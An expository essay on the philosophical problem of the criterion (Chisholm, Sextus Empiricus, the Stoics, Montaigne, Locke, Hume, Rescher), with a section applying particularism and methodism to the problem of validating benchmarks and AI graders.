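# The Problem of the Criterion: Particularism, Methodism and the Evaluation of AI Systems

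## The puzzle and the three answers to it

The problem of the criterion is an old puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge. To tell which beliefs are true, people seem to need a criterion, a rule or test that sorts true beliefs from false ones (or knowledge from mere opinion). But they also seem to need some beliefs they already know to be true in order to tell whether the criterion is sound. The ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus used the puzzle against the Stoics, and Montaigne took it up again in the sixteenth century. Philosophers discuss it today mainly because of Roderick Chisholm, an American epistemologist who published a lecture on it in 1973 and again in 1982. The same puzzle comes up when people evaluate AI systems, because they have to decide which of a system's answers are right and whether to trust the test used to mark them.

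Suppose someone wants to sort a pile of apples and throw out the bad ones before they spoil the rest. They need a test of goodness, such as the feel of the skin or the taste, and they can check the test on a few apples they already know are good. Someone who had never seen an apple before would be stuck, because they would need a test to identify the good apples and some known good apples to check the test. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) takes the apples from Descartes, who thought of beliefs as such a pile, but it also notes a limit to the comparison. People already have a way of recognizing good apples, but they cannot assume at the outset that they have one for beliefs, because the original question was which method to use.

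A method for choosing between methods does not solve the problem, because someone would then have to say how to recognize a good method of that kind, and so on without end. Chisholm also considers the answer most people would give, that we can sort beliefs well enough by following science and common sense, which means observing carefully and respecting logic and the theory of probability. He thinks this is true. But people know it only because they see that these procedures produce good beliefs, and to see that, they must already be able to tell good beliefs from bad ones. His imagined skeptic then asks why they need a general method at all.

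### Why each question waits on the other

Chisholm puts the puzzle as two pairs of questions. Question A is "What do we know? What is the extent of our knowledge?" Question B is "How are we to decide whether we know? What are the criteria of knowledge?" An answer to either would help greatly with the other. Someone who knows which apples are good could work out directions for identifying them, and someone with good directions could use them to find good apples, if there are any. The difficulty is how to begin without an answer to either question.

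Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, sets out the circle step by step. He starts with things he would claim to know, such as that he has hands and that his son is asleep in the next room. He believes many other things that he would not claim to know, so he needs to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that he has a reliable way of sorting his beliefs, one that passes the good beliefs and fails the rest. To be entitled to use it, he needs a reason to think it is reliable. But he can have such a reason only if he can already tell the good beliefs from the rest, which is the ability he set out to explain.

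Everything here hangs on the word "already". If beliefs and criteria only had to support each other, there would be no puzzle, or a much milder one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* has a version that makes the order explicit, with sources of belief (perception, memory and so on) in place of criteria. It has two premises:

1. A person can know that a belief from source K is true only after knowing that K is reliable.
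2. A person can know that K is reliable only after knowing that some beliefs from K are true.

The premises allow K to be checked against another source, as people check their memory against photographs. But the premises also apply to the eyesight people use to look at the photographs, so eyesight needs its own check. Since nobody has an infinite number of sources, the checking eventually returns to one already used.

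Without premise 1, a person could trust K from the start and learn about its reliability later. An example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel shows the problem with this. Roxanne drives a car whose gas gauge happens to be reliable, though she has no evidence that it is. She reads "full" on the gauge and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that on this occasion the gauge said "full" and the tank was full. After enough of these notes, she infers that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. Most people feel that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but without premise 1 it is hard to say where she went wrong. Epistemologists call her procedure bootstrapping.

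### Particularism, methodism and the skeptical response

Chisholm named two ways of breaking the circle, particularism and methodism. Particularists start from particular things they take themselves to know and derive the criterion from them. Methodists start from a criterion or method and use it to decide what they know. (The names have nothing to do with the moral theory called particularism or with John Wesley's church. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) calls methodism "generalism".) The skeptical response is that nobody can answer either question first, so nobody can answer either.

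Noah Lemos, a later defender of particularism, stated the disagreement as two theses, which Pickavance quotes. Both concern "epistemic" propositions, which are about knowledge or justification, such as "I know that this is a hand" as opposed to "this is a hand". The Dependence of Particular Judgments is the thesis that a person's knowledge of particular epistemic propositions, if there is any, depends on knowing general principles or criteria. The Dependence of General Principles is the thesis that knowledge of the principles depends on knowledge of particular cases. The three responses differ in which of these theses they accept.

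| Response | Do particular judgments depend on principles? | Do principles depend on particular judgments? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particularism | No | Yes |
| Methodism | Yes | No |
| Skeptical response | Yes | Yes |

The table could have another row, with "no" in both columns, for the view that people know some particular cases and some general principles independently of each other. Chisholm's list omits this view and may omit many others. Kevin McCain's survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of the Criterion*, cites the philosopher Andrew Cling, who counts eight non-skeptical responses where Chisholm saw two.

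A person can answer "yes" in both columns without being a skeptic. McCain splits the skeptical response into two assumptions: that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that if this is so, neither has an answer at all. Someone can accept the first assumption and still hope to answer both questions together, by adjusting case judgments (verdicts on single items) and general principles until they fit each other. Philosophers call the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

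The skeptical response also differs from skepticism in general. A methodist whose criterion is absolute certainty will end up denying nearly all knowledge of the outside world, but reaches that conclusion by answering question B and reasoning from the answer. The skeptic about the criterion never answers question B. On Pickavance's account, this skeptic denies that anyone can properly *claim* to know things, but need not deny that people know a great many of them. Other philosophers, including Chisholm in places, describe the loss as a failure to know that one knows.

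No one can defend any of the three answers without begging the question, that is, assuming what opponents dispute. Chisholm acknowledged that this includes his own particularism.

Pickavance doubts that particularism and methodism are really two positions, because the starting point of one can be restated as the starting point of the other. The English philosopher G. E. Moore answered skeptics by insisting that he knew he had a hand. A follower of Moore might begin with the claim "I know I have hands", or with the method of rejecting any argument which concludes that I do not know I have hands. The substance is the same either way. Locke's rule that knowledge must come from the senses can just as easily be restated as a claim about what knowledge is. Pickavance also argues that methodists face a dilemma. If they claim at the outset to know that their method is correct, they start from a piece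 of supposed knowledge, as particularists do. If they make no such claim, their choice of method looks arbitrary.

This is a fair complaint about the definitions, but particularists and methodists still seem to differ in practice. Thomas Kelly, whose account Pickavance also discusses, considers conflicts between a general principle and a verdict on a particular case. The particularist revises the principle to fit the verdict, and the methodist does the reverse. Kelly treats these as the ends of a spectrum, since most people sometimes do one and sometimes the other. When a grading procedure covers ten thousand answers and somebody objects to the mark on one of them, it is usually clear which is the rule and which is the case, even if philosophers can argue about what makes a claim general.

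### Versions of the problem, and a neighbor

Chisholm switches between different puzzles. When he paraphrases Montaigne, the task is to tell true appearances from false ones, but his questions A and B are about knowledge. These puzzles differ because a lucky guess is true but isn't knowledge. Robert Amico, who wrote a book on the problem, thinks Chisholm was wrong to believe he was discussing the same problem as Sextus.

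Fumerton (2008), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, a handbook chapter that shares its title with Chisholm's lecture, separates the search for legitimate principles of reasoning from the analysis of concepts such as knowledge and justification. This analysis has its own version of the circle, because we look at cases of knowledge to work out what knowledge requires, but we seem to need some idea of what it requires to pick out the cases. Lemos (2007), in *The problem of the criterion*, gives an example of a particularist response. Some philosophers hold that knowledge requires certainty, and Lemos replies that it does not, because people know things they are not certain of. The two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about when the word "know" applies.

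In stating the problem's most general form, McCain follows Cling in asking which propositions are true and how we can tell which are true. A person could answer both questions without a theory of truth. Narrower versions restrict the questions to a particular subject. In Michael DePaul's moral version, the questions are which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. The AI evaluation version is also narrower and mostly concerns the truth or quality of outputs, which is a separate matter from whether the system "knows" anything.

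The problem is closely related to the regress of reasons. Klein's *Infinitism* describes someone who gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason. Either this continues without end, or a reason repeats and the argument is circular, or it stops at a point for which there is no further reason. The regress concerns what supports a given belief, while the problem of the criterion concerns how to sort beliefs in the first place. The second problem can remain even after the first is answered, since a philosopher who says that reasons stop at certain basic beliefs still has to say how to recognize a basic belief. Cling regards both as instances of a single paradox about reasons, so the difference between them may not be fundamental.

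### The same puzzle in AI evaluation

Applied to an AI system's outputs instead of beliefs, Chisholm's questions are which outputs are right and which test identifies them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method, that people use to measure AI systems. A reference answer is the answer that a benchmark's makers treat as correct and score against. For open-ended tasks, such as writing advice, there may be no single correct answer, and graders use a rubric, which is a written list of marking criteria. For example, *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (2024) gives a five-level scale of helpfulness, from responses with no relevance to the question to exceptionally thorough and precise ones. An AI grader is an AI model that scores the outputs of AI models.

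Scoring takes judgment even when there is a reference answer. If the reference answer is "0.5" and a model writes "one half", a program that compares the two strings will mark the model wrong. There are many ways to write the same thing, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls the Key Problem. Evaluators can narrow the task so that a program can check it, for instance by using multiple-choice questions, or they can use an AI grader or pay people to do the marking. Whichever they choose, someone can ask how they know that the marks are right.

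The circle is easy to see in *Raising the Bar* (2024), which presents GETA, a method for testing the values of language models. According to the paper, the true scores are unobservable, so its authors judge GETA by "concurrent validity", its agreement with reference measurements that they consider more reliable. The three references are scores from public safety leaderboards, test items of the same kind as GETA's own, and test items of a different kind. This is a standard procedure with a long record in medicine and psychology, and agreement with several references is better evidence than agreement with one. But this way of deciding whether GETA measures the right thing relies on an answer to the same question about the leaderboards. If they measure the wrong thing, close agreement with them suggests that GETA does too.

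Evaluators are often better off than Chisholm's sorter of beliefs, because they have to question only one system rather than everything at once, and can use what they know from elsewhere. They can check a model's multiplication with a calculator, for example, without first answering Sextus's skeptical argument. Such outputs are like apples, which people already know how to test. The puzzle becomes a practical problem when the outputs are hard for anyone to check, or when the check shares the system's weaknesses. A team that assessed an AI grader only by the grader's own marks would be in the same position as Roxanne, who judged her gas gauge by its own readings.

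A particularist evaluator would first collect some outputs that are clearly right and some that are clearly wrong, as judged by people competent to assess them. The evaluator would then choose a test and adjust it until it reproduced those verdicts. This process would soon rule out the string comparison that marks "one half" wrong.

A methodist evaluator would start with the procedure and look for reasons to trust it that do not depend on its agreement with anyone's verdicts on the outputs. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, is a good candidate because people can examine the rules and the program before it has marked anything. Having found such reasons, the evaluator would accept the procedure's marks, including surprising ones. If the procedure failed an answer that three specialists had passed, the particularist would look for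 the fault in the procedure, while the methodist would ask the specialists to reread the answer.

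## Sextus Empiricus against the Stoic test of truth

The puzzle grew out of an ancient dispute about ordinary perception. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that people can learn what the world is like because some of their impressions cannot be false. An impression is the mental state in which something appears a certain way to someone, as when a white table looks white. The person can accept the impression, which the Stoics called assent, or hold back. The Stoics called an impression that cannot be false a cognitive impression, and used it as their criterion of truth. Their rivals the Epicureans had different criteria, namely sense impressions, feelings and "preconceptions", the general notions that people bring to experience.

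### The cognitive impression and the two eggs

As Shogry (2019), in *The Stoic Appeal to Expertise*, reports it, the Stoics' definition eventually had three clauses. A cognitive impression

1. comes from what is the case;
2. bears the imprint and seal of what is the case;
3. is of a kind that could not have come from what is not the case.

On the usual reading, clause 1 requires the impression to be true. Clause 2 requires that the object acted on the mind directly and left a clear, detailed picture of itself, so a correct but blurry impression of a friend in the fog would not qualify. Clause 3 requires that nothing false could have produced an impression of this quality. The Stoics seem to have added this clause after Arcesilaus attacked the first two. He led the Academy, Plato's school, which by then had turned skeptical.

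The Academics went for the third clause. They granted that a great many impressions satisfy the first two and denied that any impression satisfies all three. *Academic Justifications of Assent* sets out the argument, as Cicero transmits it, like this:

1. Any true impression has a possible false counterpart that nobody could tell apart from it.
2. If that is right, there are no cognitive impressions.
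3. If there are none, people must withhold assent.
4. Therefore people must withhold assent.

The Stoics accepted premises 2 and 3, so the dispute was over premise 1. The Academics supported it with dreams and madness, in which false impressions can be just as convincing as true ones, and with pairs of things that look alike. Suppose someone looks at an egg in good light, and while their back is turned, somebody else swaps it for another. The new impression seems no different from the old one, so the impression of the first egg could have come from the second, and clause 3 fails. Twins and snakes raise the same problem. The swap casts doubt only on beliefs about *which* egg this is. "Here is an egg" stays true throughout, and the Academics needed the example of dreams to cast doubt on that.

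The Stoics replied that no two objects are exactly alike, and that a trained observer can find the difference. In Cicero's dialogue, their spokesman mentions hen farmers on the island of Delos who could usually tell which hen had laid an egg by looking at it. A mother can tell her twins apart. Anyone without the training, the Stoics said, should not assent to "this is the first egg". Shogry connects this reply to the word "seal" in clause 2. The Stoics thought that the mind helps form an impression by applying concepts to what the senses deliver, and on his reading the farmer has finer concepts for eggs than other people do. The reply still allows non-experts to have some knowledge. Shogry imagines a man who knows nothing about Bach sitting next to a harpsichordist at a concert. He will miss what she hears in the counterpoint, but he can still have a cognitive impression that music is coming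 from the stage.

The farmers' skill is weaker evidence than the Stoics needed. The farmers could "usually" tell one hen's eggs from another's, but clause 3 requires an impression that could not be false. Their task was also easier than telling apart two eggs from the same hen. And it is hard to see how anyone could establish that they were right without having watched the hens, which is a check from outside the impression. But a few pairs of lookalikes do not prove the Academics' premise 1 either, because it is about every true impression.

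### Sextus's argument about any criterion

Sextus Empiricus was a physician who probably lived in the second or third century CE and belonged to a skeptical school, the Pyrrhonists. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he writes that the Pyrrhonists are still looking for the truth, while the "Dogmatists", including the Stoics and Epicureans, think they have found it, and the Academics, another skeptical school, say that nobody can find it.

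Some of his objections resemble the Academic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) quotes his comparison between sense impressions and a portrait of Socrates. Someone who has never met Socrates cannot tell whether the portrait is a good likeness, and the intellect, which only ever has the impressions, is in the same position with respect to external things. (Sextus may be misreading the Stoics here.) His best-known argument needs neither portraits nor eggs. It takes up a few lines in book 2 and applies to any criterion whatever. In steps:

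1. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a criterion of truth and, if there is, what it is.
2. To settle the disagreement, they need an agreed criterion to judge it by.
3. To have an agreed criterion, they must already have settled the disagreement.
4. They might assume a criterion without argument, but then an opponent can assume a different one.
5. They might judge their criterion by a second criterion, but the second needs a third, and so on without end.
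6. They might try to prove that their criterion is correct, but a proof needs a criterion to show that it is sound, and that criterion needs a proof.
7. So they should suspend judgment about the criterion.

The passage itself only says that the search for a criterion is blocked. Step 7 comes from the end of Sextus's discussion.

An example from Vlasits's *Pyrrhonism and the Dialectical Methods* makes step 2 easier to accept. A straightedge is useful for checking whether other things are straight because its user doesn't doubt that it is straight. If two carpenters disagree about whether it is straight, laying it against a plank won't help them, and one of them will want another straightedge to check it against.

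Steps 4 to 6 use argument patterns that ancient skeptics kept ready for any subject, called the modes of Agrippa after an otherwise obscure skeptic. In book 1 Sextus explains what is wrong with each way out. Someone who merely assumes a claim is no more believable than an opponent who assumes the opposite. Sextus adds that if assuming things is acceptable, people might as well assume the conclusion they wanted and skip the argument. He also says that assuming something true without proving it makes it look suspicious, which seems a weaker point, since it would still be true. The regress has no starting point, and nobody can get through infinitely many proofs. In a circle, each of two claims needs support from the other first, so neither gets any and Sextus suspends judgment about both.

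Sextus ends the discussion by leaving open whether there is a criterion. He says that the Dogmatists have made a plausible case for one, that he has set plausible arguments against it, and that the two sides seem about equal. He also says that denying that a criterion exists would itself be dogmatic, and he does not claim that nothing is true. Vlasits concludes that the argument leaves methods of inquiry open to investigation, rather than showing that none is any good. On his reading, Sextus was answering critics who said that skeptics never reach the truth because they inquire in the wrong way. Those critics are in no position to make that complaint until they can say what the right way is.

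Sextus's conclusion depends on more than the seven steps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, suspending judgment in his sense requires considering arguments on both sides, and someone who finds a flaw in every argument for a criterion has looked at only one side. Sextus mentions the arguments in favor but does not spell them out, so a reader of book 2 has to trust him, in part, that the two sides balance. He does give the arguments in favor of signs and proofs, which he attacks in the same way later in the book.

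### Whether a criterion needs a defense

People can often use a test well without being able to defend it. The farmers on Delos presumably had no theory of perception, and they could judge eggs without having to refute an Academic. The Stoics thought that everyone's perception works in a similar way.

Modern scholars disagree about what Sextus could consistently believe. Jonathan Barnes and Myles Burnyeat, both historians of ancient philosophy, argued that he had to give up even everyday beliefs, such as that the bathwater is tepid, because he had no criterion for choosing between conflicting appearances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that suspending judgment about whether there is a criterion is different from lacking one. If perception is a criterion, as the Epicureans held, a skeptic who doubts this still has it, and could lose it only by something as drastic as putting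 out his eyes. Barnes conceded in a footnote that a Pyrrhonist may have a criterion without believing that he does.

Sextus also relies on a standard he does not defend. He distinguishes a criterion for deciding what is real from one for deciding what to do, and for the second he goes by appearances. He eats when he is hungry, follows the local laws and customs, and practices a trade. He grants that honey tastes sweet but leaves open whether it is sweet in its own nature. A Stoic might complain that nobody's criterion needs more defense than Sextus gives this one. But the Stoic also says his criterion delivers the truth about things, which Sextus does not claim for appearances.

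The argument still applies when people disagree. Suppose two of the farmers confidently name different hens. One of them may be reliable and may even know which hen it was, but "I can just see it" gives a buyer no reason to believe one farmer over the other. A criterion can work without a defense, but people who must decide whose criterion to trust need more than its user's confidence.

Even for disagreements, step 2 looks too strong. In a parallel passage about proof, which Vlasits quotes, Sextus says that disputed matters are unclear to the extent that people dispute them. By that standard, one stubborn opponent could make anything unclear. And people who disagree about the criterion may still agree about many cases. A Stoic and an Epicurean can both see that it is daytime, and they could test their criteria on such cases. Sextus does not consider this option in the passage. He would probably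 have called it another assumption and asked what they would do when someone disputed one of the cases.

### Whether the argument defeats itself

If every proof needs an approved criterion, then so does Sextus's proof that the Dogmatists cannot establish one. Ancient critics similarly objected that anyone who proves there are no proofs has produced a proof. Sextus willingly included this objection in his book because he needed arguments for proof to balance the ones against it.

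Sextus has two further answers. First, a skeptic only reports how things seem. When Sextus says "I determine nothing", he means that he is currently unable to affirm or deny the matters in question, and he is not laying down a doctrine about them. Second, he compares skeptical expressions to purgative drugs, which flush themselves out of the body together with the fluids they were meant to remove. Similarly, he says when introducing the modes that they may be unsound.

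Sienkiewicz (2013), in *Five Modes of Scepticism*, thinks a skeptic can use the modes one at a time without holding any theory, because answering a single argument with an opposing one that seems equally strong takes only skill. But combining the modes to block every possible reply depends on assumptions about what justification requires, and a person without theoretical beliefs cannot make them. This is a serious difficulty for the passage on the criterion, which uses the modes of assumption, regress and circularity together to block every reply.

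The historian of philosophy Michael Frede read the skeptic as borrowing the Dogmatists' assumptions for the length of the argument, to show them where their own standards lead. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether Sextus believes the premises, as long as the Stoics do. This seems the safest way to understand him, but it limits the argument's reach. A reader who never thought that a disputed criterion must have a proof can reject that premise, and Sextus has no grounds for insisting on it.

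### From Montaigne's wheel to Chisholm

Floridi (1993), in *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge*, traces how the argument reached the twentieth century. Montaigne read little Greek, so he probably used Henri Estienne's 1562 Latin translation of the *Outlines* for his essay "Apology for Raymond Sebond". Montaigne writes that we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to check the instrument, and an instrument to check the demonstration, and so "nous voilà au rouet" (here we are on the wheel). He argues that the senses cannot settle the dispute because they are uncertain themselves, and that every reason needs another reason, without end.

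Floridi regards Montaigne's version as little more than a rewording of Sextus. It is very close to steps 5 and 6 but leaves out bare assumption. Writers in this period also used the circle to humble human reason and make room for religious faith, which was not Sextus's purpose. In 1644 the philosopher Pierre Gassendi used it against Descartes, who seemed to rely on God to guarantee his clear and distinct perceptions, and on those same perceptions to prove that God exists. Gassendi used Sextus's Greek term for circular reasoning, *diallelus*.

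Désiré Mercier, a Belgian philosopher who became a cardinal, took up the problem in a textbook on what he called criteriology, the study of certainty and its grounds. He described the criterion as the warhorse of skepticism and quoted Montaigne's wheel as a clever version of Sextus's circle. Mercier asked whether people know the truth and whether they have an instrument for telling it from falsehood, questions close to Chisholm's two. Chisholm acknowledged Mercier's influence, and Floridi thinks Chisholm probably found the Montaigne passage in Mercier's textbook.

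Despite the continuous history, the wording of Sextus's passage gives some support to Amico's view, which McCain reports, that Chisholm's problem is not the one Sextus posed. Sextus asks about a criterion of truth, while Chisholm asks about knowledge. Sextus's circle runs between a criterion and either a proof or the end of a dispute. The particular known things that form half of Chisholm's circle do not appear in the passage.

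Floridi finds more continuity, because he thinks all these versions are about whether a *theory* of knowledge can justify itself. Any such theory is itself supposed knowledge, so its justification must rest on assumptions, be circular or continue forever. People may still know many things, but they cannot show that they do without relying on some view of what knowledge is. Floridi admits that Sextus also aimed his argument at knowledge itself, and that the sharp distinction between knowledge and theories of it came later. But he thinks the attack on theories was the main one, and he notes that Chisholm, replying to Amico, said explicitly that his own problem was of this kind. Floridi also considers the damage limited, since circular reasoning does not make a theory of knowledge contradictory, although it does leave the theory unable to convince a skeptic.

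This reading fits the farmers well, since it allows that they know their eggs and leaves the Stoics the harder job of proving it. It also explains why the same few lines could be used against Stoics, Descartes and modern epistemologists. Still, Amico's point seems to matter for anyone looking for a way out of the problem. Sextus starts from a dispute, which the two parties can sometimes settle by finding cases they both accept. Chisholm's puzzle can arise even for a person who has nobody to disagree with, because that person still has to decide which cases to accept.

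## Methodism in Locke's and Hume's empiricism

A methodist starts with a rule and uses it to decide which cases to accept. Chisholm's main examples are John Locke and David Hume, British empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who held that knowledge comes from sense experience. On Chisholm's account, Locke judges whether a belief is likely to be knowledge by whether it derives from sense experience, or more exactly, whether it bears certain relations to the believer's sensations, though Chisholm does not say which relations.

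Hume suggested applying the rule to the books in a library. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he imagines picking up a volume of theology or "school metaphysics" and asking first whether it contains abstract reasoning about quantity or number, and then whether it contains experimental reasoning about matters of fact. If it contains neither, the reader should burn it, because it can contain "nothing but sophistry and illusion". Chisholm quotes only the end of this passage, but the first question matters because it makes an exception for mathematics.

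### Four beliefs under the rule

How many beliefs pass the empiricist test depends on how a belief must be related to sensations, which Chisholm leaves open. If sensations only have to prompt a belief, nearly every belief passes, including those caused by hallucinations. Chisholm attacks a much stricter rule, under which people can know only what their sensations guarantee, which is little more than the sensations themselves.

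Someone who believes "this is a hand" sees a shape and perhaps feels some warmth, but the belief is also about a physical thing that continues to exist while its owner is asleep. Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the senses cannot supply this part of the belief. They cannot show that an object exists unperceived, because they would have to operate after they had stopped operating. They also cannot show that the object is separate from the mind, since they convey only a single perception and no hint of anything beyond it. Hume says that when we look at our limbs, we strictly perceive impressions (his word for sensations and feelings), not our body. People infer fire from smoke because they have observed the two together, but nobody has observed a hand except through impressions, so the senses support only the belief "there is an impression of a hand".

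Nobody senses that 7 + 5 = 12. A child can count seven apples and then five more, but the equation covers anything that can be counted, not just those apples. The belief therefore fails the strict empiricist rule, although Hume's exception for number would allow it.

The evidence that other people have minds consists of their faces, voices and movements. A person who cannot infer a hand from impressions cannot infer other people's bodies either. Even if the bodies are granted, inferring a pain from a wince takes a further step, and people have observed both only in their own case. So the belief in other minds fails too. Chisholm adds that on Hume's view nobody can even know that there is a "you" who has the sensations.

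Tomorrow's sunrise has not yet produced any sensations, so the belief in it rests on past sunrises and on the assumption that the future will be like the past. Anyone who defends this assumption by its past success is assuming it again. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says that even after a thousand trials we cannot give a satisfactory reason for believing that a stone will fall or that fire will burn. Chisholm thinks a consistent Hume could not have relied on past sunrises either, because the only sensations anyone could be sure of are present ones.

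| Belief | Strict rule | Hume's two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is a hand | Fails | Passes, if people may take physical objects for granted |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | Fails | Passes as reasoning about number |
| Other people have minds | Fails | Passes only if inferring minds from behavior counts as experimental reasoning |
| The sun will rise tomorrow | Fails | Passes as experimental reasoning |

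Hume's library test is much milder than the strict rule. An astronomy book is full of experimental reasoning, so Hume would keep it, even though its author cannot give a satisfactory reason for relying on the past.

### Whether Locke and Hume held this view

The difference between the two columns suggests that Chisholm does not describe Hume quite fairly. Chisholm cites Hume's remark that it is vain to ask "whether there be body", and takes it to mean that we cannot know whether physical things exist. But Hume goes on to say in the *Treatise* that "we must take for granted in all our reasonings" that body exists. He thinks it is worth asking instead what causes people to believe in it. *Hume on the Ordinary Distinction Between Objective and Subjective Impressions* (1993) takes him to mean that asking whether bodies exist is idle because nobody can help believing in them.

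Chisholm still has a point, because in the same paragraph Hume says that no philosophical argument can establish the existence of body, and he later concludes that reason could never give us any assurance of it. If knowledge requires that assurance, people do not know that they have hands. But Hume does not tell anyone to discard the belief. Peter Millican's *Introduction* (2007) to the *Enquiry* finds the later book more discriminating than the *Treatise*. On his reading, Hume accepts that human reason has a humble basis and uses it to defend disciplined science against metaphysics and superstition. The library test fits this reading better than Chisholm's.

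Locke and Hume probably did not begin with a rule, either. Hume argued from cases that simple ideas derive from impressions. He found "by constant experience" that the impression always comes first. To give a child the idea of scarlet, for example, he would show the child something scarlet. Locke wrote that knowledge "begins in particulars and spreads itself by degrees to generals". The lecture notes *Selected Locke Criticisms For PHH 3402* discuss this remark along with Leibniz's reply that people do learn in this order, but that the general truths must already hold if anyone is to recognize the particulars. Locke too may have meant only the order of learning, so the remark does not make him a particularist. Still, Chisholm seems to simplify Locke when he has him arrive at his rule "somehow". Chisholm's objections are best read as objections to the strict rule, regardless of who held it.

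### Chisholm's two objections

Chisholm objects that every form of methodism rests on a criterion that is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". He finds this especially odd in empiricists, who want to proceed cautiously from experience but begin with a sweeping generalization. Suppose a rival proposes that only absolutely certain beliefs count as knowledge. An empiricist cannot object that this rule wrongly excludes beliefs about hands or sunrises, because a methodist must choose a rule before trusting any judgment about particular cases.

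The breadth of the rule makes this worse, because a mistake in the rule can affect every verdict, while a mistake about one hand is only one false belief. The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Epistemology* (2003), likewise counts general claims to knowledge as more vulnerable than particular ones, other things being equal.

Chisholm also objects to empiricism in particular. He says its followers throw out the good apples with the bad and keep only "a few parings or skins with no meat behind them". All four beliefs above fail the strict rule, but Chisholm thinks people plainly know such things.

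### Whether the rule passes its own test

The empiricists' claim that only beliefs derived from sense experience count as knowledge is itself a belief. Hauptli (2009), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*, remarks that their commitment to the method seems at odds with what the method should allow. Nobody can see or touch the rule's truth, and the rule is not about quantity or number. To pass Hume's test, it would have to rest on experimental reasoning, perhaps a survey like his survey of ideas and impressions.

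But a survey of where ideas come from does not show which beliefs are knowledge, since someone can build a superstition entirely out of ideas that came from experience. The survey would have to cover known beliefs, and the surveyor would have to recognize them before having the rule, as particularists do. The result would also be a generalization from past cases, like the belief about tomorrow's sunrise, and would fail the strict rule for the same reason. So empiricists who hold the rule strictly cannot know that it is correct, and those who accept it because it fits known cases are no longer methodists.

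The rule could still be true without anyone knowing it. An empiricist could also adopt it as a policy without claiming to know it, but then, as Pickavance argued, the choice looks arbitrary.

### Replies on behalf of methodism

Chisholm accepts that people can know some general truths without first collecting cases. He calls a proposition an axiom if it is necessarily true and understanding it is enough to know that it is true. A plausible example is that if A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Chisholm also thinks that adequate criteria of knowledge are necessarily true, although he finds them by examining cases. A methodist can ask why nobody could know such a criterion directly, as people know axioms. This is a good reply to the claim that every broad starting point is arbitrary, but it does little to support the empiricist rule, because many people understand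 that rule and reject it.

A rule can also expose mistakes that everyone shares. Hume points out that people think the moderate heat of a fire is in the fire, but that the pain of going too close is only in themselves, although the senses give no basis for treating the two differently. He adds that people are so attached to the ordinary view of colors, sounds and heat that they think their own senses refute the philosophers who reject it. An investigator who began with the verdicts everyone accepts would fit the criterion to "the heat is in the fire", while one who began with a rule to treat similar sensations alike would question that verdict. A careful particularist might also notice the inconsistency by comparing heat with pain. But if people's verdicts were all wrong in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

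Chisholm's complaint that empiricism throws out good apples with the bad assumes that we already know which apples are good. Hauptli finds the criticism less compelling because it presumes particularism. Robert Amico, as McCain reports, similarly objects that Chisholm gives no good independent reason to reject methodism. Methodists whose rule implies that people know only their own sensations can reply that they have discovered how little people know.

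A particularist can answer that people often reject an argument because of where it ends. Sider, in *Chisholm*, a handout for philosophy students, illustrates this with an old algebraic trick:

1. Suppose that x = y.
2. Multiply both sides by x, so that x² = xy.
3. Subtract y² from both sides, so that x² − y² = xy − y².
4. Factor both sides, so that (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y).
5. Cancel x − y, so that x + y = y.
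6. Since x = y, it follows that 2y = y, and so 2 = 1.

Readers who cannot find the mistake are still right to reject the conclusion. (The mistake is in step 5, because x − y is zero.) Chisholm can likewise infer that something is wrong with the empiricist rule from the fact that people know they have hands.

But the two situations differ in that everyone agrees that 2 is not 1, whereas methodists and particularists disagree about whether people may claim to know about their hands before they have a criterion. Nearly everyone already trusts such cases and therefore has a strong reason to reject the strict rule, but a convinced methodist has no such reason.

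### Rescher's test by practical success

Chisholm did not rule out methodism permanently. As McCain points out, he wanted philosophers to stay open to finding a version better than empiricism. Rescher's version is a candidate. Rescher agrees with the skeptics that nobody can check a criterion of truth by comparing its results with the truth, so he checks whether the method works in practice.

In *Epistemology*, Rescher defends the method of accepting the claims that fit together best with the "data". Data are claims with some initial plausibility, such as those of the senses and memory, and Rescher treats them only as candidates for truth. He compares the task to solving a jigsaw puzzle with extra pieces, where the solver finds out which pieces belong by seeing which ones fit together. If this is right, inquirers can arrive at truths without starting from any known truths, which the circle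 seemed to rule out.

Bertrand Russell objected that more than one body of beliefs can be coherent, since a novelist might invent a false past that fits everything we know. Rescher replies that beliefs must cohere with the data of experience, not just with one another. This reply seems inadequate, because Russell's imagined past already fits what we know. To choose between rival accounts of the same data, Rescher needs further principles, such as preferring the simpler explanation, and those principles need support too.

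Rescher supports principles of inquiry such as simplicity and uniformity with two cycles of checking. In the theoretical cycle, the principles guide inquiry, and the resulting picture of the world should in turn show why it makes sense to rely on them. In the practical cycle, people use the results to predict and control events, and revise their methods when they fail. Rescher thinks of the history of inquiry as a competition in which science beat astrology, numerology and the reading of entrails. The principles therefore have a track record, which the empiricist rule lacked. He grants that even the losing methods had some successes, and that in a sufficiently different world a preference for simplicity might lead people astray.

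The practical cycle keeps this from being coherence alone. Whether an eclipse occurs doesn't depend on what the astronomer believes, so Rescher (2016), in *Pragmatic Procedure*, describes practical success as a "thought-independent control" on our methods. Success is still not the same as truth, since a false theory can predict eclipses well. Someone also has to observe whether the eclipse occurred, which requires a judgment about a particular case. Chisholm's skeptic raised the same difficulty about science and common sense.

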